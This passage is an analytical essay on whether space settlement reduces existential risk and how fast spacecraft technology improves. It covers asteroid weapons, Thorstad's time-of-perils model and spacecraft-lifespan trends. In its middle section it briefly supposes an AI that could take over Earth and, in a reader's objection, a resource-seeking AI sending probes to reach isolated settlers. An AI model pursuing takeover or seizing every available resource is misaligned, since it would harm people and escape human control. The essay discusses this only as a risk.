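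Ćirković's reply is persuasive that a settlement on Mars won't produce alien species any time soon. But its military points concern wars between stars, while Deudney is worried about the solar system, where distances are far shorter. Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, starts from NASA's test on Dimorphos. The skill needed to push an asteroid away from Earth could also be used to aim one at it. Deudney roughly estimates that the asteroids that come near Earth's orbit could release ten million to a hundred million times as much energy as all nuclear weapons.

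Deudney thinks that countries on Earth are unlikely to attack each other with asteroids, because the damage to the climate would ruin the attacker as well. Deudney sees colonies on Mars or the asteroids as the plausible attackers, since they would escape that damage. Humanity's eggs would no longer all be in one basket, Deudney writes, but "egg-smashing with large rocks" would be widely available. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, Deudney proposes letting only a consortium of leading states map and divert asteroids. Members of those states' militaries could staff it instead of international civil servants, and Deudney expects the states' suspicion of each other to keep it from growing into a world government.

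The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply to Deudney's book, makes a good case that asteroids are poor weapons, harder to hide and aim than nuclear ones. Changing an asteroid's arrival by only a few minutes may be enough to make it miss Earth, but steering one into Earth takes years of precise control. A suitable asteroid might not pass near a chosen target for centuries, and any decent tracking system would notice the change of course.

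That last point does not remove Deudney's main concern. A government on Mars could use nuclear weapons against Earth without suffering the nuclear winter, so it would lack one of the strongest reasons countries now have for restraint. It would still have to fear retaliation, especially because sealed habitats are fragile. It is hard to know whether its safety from nuclear winter or its fear of retaliation would matter more, and neither side gives a probability.

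The essay also argues that critics should compare a future with settlements to one without them. A nuclear war that might otherwise kill everyone would leave survivors in the settlements, who could repopulate Earth. This is the right comparison, but the result depends on how much risk the settlements remove and how much they add. In the three-settlement illustration, they reduce the chance of losing everyone by about one percentage point per century, so they would be worth having unless they added more than that in new common-cause risk. If they reduced it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, a very small added chance of a war that reached every settlement would cancel the benefit.

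### How much of the total risk settlement could remove

The philosopher David Thorstad's work bears on which of those cases is closer to the truth. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model in which each century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

In this model, the future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the starting risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century, because survivors face the same danger in the next. High and lasting risk therefore weakens the case for reducing any one danger.

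The result changes if risk is high now but will soon fall, a view Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If a 20 percent risk lasted two centuries and then fell to 0.01 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries, the same cut would be worth about three.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and others have suggested that settling space could end the dangerous period. Thorstad agrees that it would greatly reduce natural risks, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer large impacts or eruptions in quick succession. But Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000. Ord attributes most of the total to engineered diseases and to AI with goals that conflict with ours. Thorstad thinks that an AI able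 to take over Earth, or a group able to infect everyone on it, would probably also reach a few colonists on Mars.

A settlement would go on reducing risk for as long as it lasted, so a fairer test is a cut in every century. In Thorstad's model that is worth

(v / r) × f / (1 − f)

If the total risk stayed at one in six per century and settlement removed only Ord's natural part, settlement would add about 0.0036 of a century, or four months, to humanity's expected survival. If people had first reduced the human-made risk to one in 10,000 per century, settlement would halve the remaining risk and add 5,000 centuries. On these assumptions, a hedge against natural disasters becomes valuable mainly after humanity has dealt with the risks it creates.

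Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disputes the assumption that settlement would do little about human-made dangers. He argues that humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of settlements survived. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity, and might cut off contact. A hostile AI or computer virus spreading by radio could not reach them unless someone received it. Distance would also discourage war, because countries that hardly interact, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, have little to fight about.

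One reader objects that an AI would not need a receiver, since it could send a probe, which is much easier than sending colonists. Existing spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so nowhere in the solar system is very far away. Rendall answers that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that defenders who saw the probe coming would have the advantage. The reader replies that an AI seeking every available resource would have a motive.

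Rendall does not claim to have shown that people should settle space, and concedes that trying might create worse dangers than it removes. The proposal also makes self-sufficiency more urgent, because a colony that trades with Earth can put off making its own microchips, but one that cuts itself off has to make everything from that day on. Rendall suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology altogether, but settlers on Mars as it is now would need that technology to breathe.

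## How settlement might be reached, and how fast space technology improves

According to Bentham's review on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, Berleant's book advises pioneers to settle remote and inhospitable places on Earth before going to space, so that they can perfect both the technology and the society of a self-sustaining settlement (p. 106). Bentham suggests Antarctica.

An experiment in Arizona shows why practice would help. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses, for two years. Microbes in the soil used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after about sixteen months the managers had to pump more in. A settlement on Mars with the same fault would need a large reserve of oxygen or a quick way to make it.

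A practice settlement could not reproduce Martian gravity or radiation, and its residents would be tempted to rely on cheap imports. Antarctic research stations bring in food and fuel because that costs much less than producing them on the ice, and a town there would probably do the same unless its founders banned deliveries for years at a time. A town with such a ban would help show how many people and machines self-sufficiency takes, which both sides of the dispute over Mars now have to estimate.

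For Berleant, the next step in settlement would be the moon or Mars. The moon is only about three days away, so help could arrive quickly. Mars takes months to reach but has more of what living things need.

### Plants for Mars

In the 2010 post on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, Berleant rules out terraforming the moon with plants because they need carbon dioxide and water. Mars has both, though its water is ice. Venus's surface is far too hot, but Berleant thinks algae might float high in its atmosphere, where temperatures are reasonable.

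Berleant's precedent for making a planet's air breathable is Earth, where plants added oxygen to air that had none. Earth's example offers less hope of doing this quickly, because microbes in the oceans did much of the work and the whole change took around two billion years.

The genes from *Pyrococcus furiosus* destroy free radicals, reactive molecules that build up in a stressed plant and damage its cells. Researchers have also put these genes into tomatoes, which Berleant notes could help feed settlers. But plants on Mars would also have to withstand cold, since the average temperature there is about −63°C.

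A desert moss, *Syntrichia caninervis*, already has much of the cold tolerance that Berleant's plants would need. Space Settlement Progress' *Perspectives on Mars terraforming research* reports that Chinese researchers froze samples at −80°C for three or five years. After a month of normal cultivation, the moss had regrown branches at about 90 percent of the usual rate. The team also kept samples for up to seven days in a chamber that simulated Martian air, pressure, ultraviolet light and temperatures, from −60°C at night to 20°C by day. These grew new branches after 15 days of recovery.

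The moss survived Martian conditions, but the experiment did not show that it could grow in them. Water boils at about 1°C at the chamber's pressure, so a plant would seldom have liquid water. A plan in *Nature Astronomy*, which Space Settlement Progress also describes, would therefore warm the planet before introducing hardy organisms. Orbiting mirrors, insulating blankets over the ice and engineered particles in the air might raise temperatures by 30°C within a few decades. The average would still be near −33°C. Building up enough oxygen to breathe could take more than another century, though plants under domes could be useful much sooner.

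### Other stars

The planets that prompted the Vice interview are 22 light-years away. Berleant said that nobody yet knows how to build a ship that could get people there in a reasonable time, but added that time would pass more slowly aboard a ship travelling near the speed of light. If the distance is d light-years and the ship travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, the trip takes d / v years on Earth. The time aboard is

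(d / v) × √(1 − v²)

At 90 percent of light speed, the trip would take about 24 years as measured on Earth and 11 as measured aboard the ship. At 99 percent, those times would fall to 22 and 3 years. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to 90 percent of light speed would take as much energy as the world now uses in nearly two centuries, even with a perfectly efficient engine, and the ship would then have to slow down.

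Berleant seems to have had a slower ship in mind, since they imagined people on Earth saying that their great-great-grandchildren might hear of its arrival. At 90 percent of light speed, news of the arrival would reach Earth only 46 years after departure. At 20 percent, it would take 132 years, which fits the remark better. The clocks aboard would hardly slow, though, and the passengers would travel for about 108 years, so their ship would have to be a self-sufficient settlement before it reached the planet.

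### Why Berleant's group measured lifespans

Berleant's spending rule uses past rates of progress to estimate when such advances could arrive. Since 2017, he and several colleagues have tried to measure the rate of progress for spacecraft.

Nobody can measure progress in space exploration directly, so the group needed a proxy that rises as the technology improves. The launch mass of deep-space craft changed little or not at all over time, while a score combining several features of each mission rose exponentially. But the group cautioned in The Space Review that tuning several parameters risks overfitting, which means matching the existing data so closely that the curve predicts new data badly.

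In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) used a single measure, how long a spacecraft keeps working. The study, which The Space Review first published in January 2019, covers spacecraft that explored at least one body beyond Earth, not counting the sun.

Plotting each craft's lifespan against its launch year makes recent craft look worse than they are. A craft launched three years ago has a known lifespan only if it has already failed, while its longer-lived contemporaries are still working. This bias affects launch years as far back as 1977, because Voyager 1 and 2, launched that year, were still transmitting when the group did the study. The group called the bias "unfixable" and instead plotted lifespans against the year each craft stopped working.

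### Moore's law and Wright's law

The group compared two general laws of technological progress. In its general form, Moore's law holds that performance doubles at regular intervals. For all the craft in the study, the best fit was

lifespan in years = 2^(−4.6642 + 0.13817 × (end year − 1959))

This gives about two weeks for a craft that stopped at the start of 1959, and a doubling time of about seven years.

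Wright's law relates progress to production instead of time. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, observed in 1936 that the cost of building an airplane fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the number built. In general,

performance = B × Nʷ

where N is the number produced so far and B and w are constants that depend on the technology. The group numbered the craft in the order they stopped working and added seven, for the probes that failed before Luna 1 became the first to explore another world. The best exponent w was 2.528, so lifespan increased about sixfold with each doubling of production, or doubled with every 32 percent increase.

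The two laws fit about equally well, with errors of 2.485 for Moore's law and 2.459 for Wright's. The paper does not give units, but if the errors are in powers of two, as on its main graph, a craft's lifespan typically differed from either law's prediction by a factor of between five and six.

Spacecraft lifespans rose dramatically until the 1990s and then improved little, a slowdown that the seven-year doubling time also does not show. One possible reason is that newcomers build short-lived craft at first, such as the Manfred Memorial Moon Mission of 2014, a small commercial probe from Luxembourg that lasted about 11 days. To exclude newcomers, the group looked at NASA's missions separately and found a doubling time of 17 years since about 1990, so NASA's progress had slowed too.

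Berleant and colleagues say the dream of a satellite that lasts 100 years will come true if present trends continue. For deep-space craft, the seven-year trend reaches a 100-year lifespan in about 2041 and the NASA trend in about 2085. Wright's law gives a much later date because it requires about 550 craft to have stopped working, and only 140 had done so by the end of 2022. At the average rate since 1959, a little over two a year, the total would reach 550 in the early 2200s.

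So two curves that fit the past equally well give forecasts more than a century and a half apart. Such a gap is unusual. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested 51 products and technologies and found that the laws tend to forecast about equally well, because total production of many products grows exponentially. Production of deep-space craft has not kept doubling like this. Berleant's group hopes that tourism and mining will change that, in which case spacecraft lifespans could rise much faster than the early 2200s date suggests.

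### What the end date does to the trend

The date of 2041 has a worse problem, because a craft that stopped working then after 100 years would have left Earth in 1941, before there were any spacecraft. From about 2038 on, the seven-year curve gives lifespans longer than the history of deep-space exploration. The NASA curve has a similar problem, since a craft that reached 100 years in 2085 would have left in 1985, and NASA launched no planetary missions between 1978 and 1989. Howell, Berleant and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Is technological progress a random walk?* that ordinary curve fitting leads to such "absurd scenarios".

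Plotting spacecraft lifespans by end date can also create an upward trend where there has been no progress. Suppose every craft was equally likely to last any length of time from a day to 20 years. Those that stopped in the first few years of spaceflight would all be short-lived, because none could yet be old, so the average lifespan would climb for two decades.

This probably did not produce most of the early rise. A craft that stopped at the start of 1965 could have lasted up to six years, but the fitted curve gives less than four weeks, so lifespans were far below the limit. Some of the rise may instead reflect a change in missions. Luna 2 lasted a day and a half in 1959 because it crashed into the moon as planned, while a probe to Saturn has to work for years to get there.

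Once lifespans are long, plotting them by end date has the opposite effect and makes progress look slower. If craft launched in 2000 last 20 years and craft launched in 2010 last 40, lifespan has doubled in ten years of launches. But the older craft stop working in 2020 and the newer ones in 2050, so the doubling seems to take 30 years when plotted by end date.

Tsai and Berleant (2025), in *Trend Extrapolation for Technology Forecasting*, try to correct for this by converting between the two dates. Since a craft's launch date is its end date minus its lifespan, they rewrite the doubling formula as

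lifespan = L₀ × 2^((end year − lifespan − 1959) / T)

where L₀ is the lifespan of a craft launched in 1959 and T is the doubling time. They would fit this to craft that have stopped, then use the same L₀ and T to predict lifespan from launch date. In the new study, a pair of neural networks takes the place of the formula. One learns from end dates, and its predictions then train the other to work from launch dates.

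This may not remove much of the bias. The networks are trained only on craft that have stopped working, which excludes the 37 of 177 that were still working. According to the paper, the end-date network's input for each craft also includes that craft's lifespan, which is the number the network is supposed to predict.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method, includes craft that are still working, counting each one at every age it has reached so far. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell applies it to SpaceX's internet satellites in *Starlink Lifetime Statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages. If 10 percent of satellites that reach age three fail within a year, and 10 percent of those that reach age four fail within the next, then about 81 percent of three-year-olds should reach five. Estimates for deep-space craft would be rough because only a few launch each year, but the method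 would at least partly correct the bias that Berleant's group called unfixable.

Howell and colleagues also tested whether lifespans follow a random walk with drift, in which each surprise permanently shifts everything that follows, so forecasts grow steadily less certain. They found that lifespans instead scatter around a trend, which would mean that a few early failures need not throw off the long-run forecast. The evidence is not overwhelming, since one of their main tests gave a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. It also does not rule out a change in the trend itself, like the slowdown after 1990.

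### Satellites and the choice of a lifespan

Berleant and colleagues also applied both laws to the lifespans of satellites around Earth. Their text gives a doubling time of 15 years, as does *Moore's Law and Space Exploration* (Howell, Kodali and colleagues, 2019), but the equation printed with the graph uses 12.17 years. With the equation's starting value, satellites would reach a 100-year lifespan in about 2048 if the doubling time were 12 years, and in about 2070 if it were 15.

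The data are also weak. The group's source, McDowell's catalog, does not directly record when a satellite stops being useful, so the group mostly used the year it fell back into the atmosphere, which depends heavily on how high it orbited. The group left out the 43 percent of satellites listed as still in orbit, many of them dead, and conceded that this could greatly bias the result.

Batthula, Segall and colleagues (2022), in *Future Satellite Lifetime Prediction from the Historical Trend in Satellite Half-Lives*, grouped satellites by launch year and estimated each group's half-life, the time it takes to lose half of the remaining satellites. The 43 satellites launched in 1961 had a half-life of 0.8 years, and 38 of them were gone by the end of that year. Half-lives later rose, then leveled off and even declined. Berleant and his coauthors think a likely reason is that satellites improve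 so quickly that owners want to replace them sooner. They report growing interest in satellites meant to last only seven or eight years.

If so, a shorter lifespan can be a sign of faster progress, so lifespan is a poor proxy for progress in satellites. It may work better for deep-space craft, which are much harder to replace.

### Money and time

Progress may depend on money as well as time. In *Spacecraft for Deep Space Exploration*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2021) modeled the lifespans of the longest-lived craft from each launch year between 1959 and 1999. Using both launch date and NASA's average budget over several years fit the data better than using the date alone. In the model, a 1 percent larger budget was associated with a lifespan about 1 percent longer, and lifespans doubled about every 11 or 12 years at a constant budget.

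The authors conclude that more funding would speed up progress. That is plausible, but their method could exaggerate the effect because a larger budget can pay for more spacecraft, and the longest-lived of ten will usually outlast the longest-lived of two even if all are equally well made. The model also leaves more than 60 percent of the variation unexplained.

Still, the result supports the objection that Berleant's spending rule does not account for how funding affects dates. Tsai and Berleant now list the assumption that progress is automatic as a key limitation of Moore's law. Wright's law avoids this assumption because it predicts improvement only as more spacecraft are built.

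### From durable machines to living people

None of these trends shows when a settlement could become self-sufficient. The Voyager probes have lasted for decades, but they carry no one who needs air, food or medical care. Engineers have kept them going partly by switching off instruments to save power, and a settlement could not do that with life support. A settlement also does not need machines that last 100 years if its people can repair and replace them.

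Berleant and colleagues suggest that one way to make spacecraft last much longer would be to build lasting settlements on the moon or Mars and use the craft as part of the structure. Settlement would then cause longer spacecraft lifespans, so a forecast of longer lifespans could not show when settlement will be possible.

A more relevant measure would be how long a group of people can live without supplies from outside. Berleant's practice settlements could provide this measure if each one recorded how long it lasted before needing a delivery and what it ran out of.
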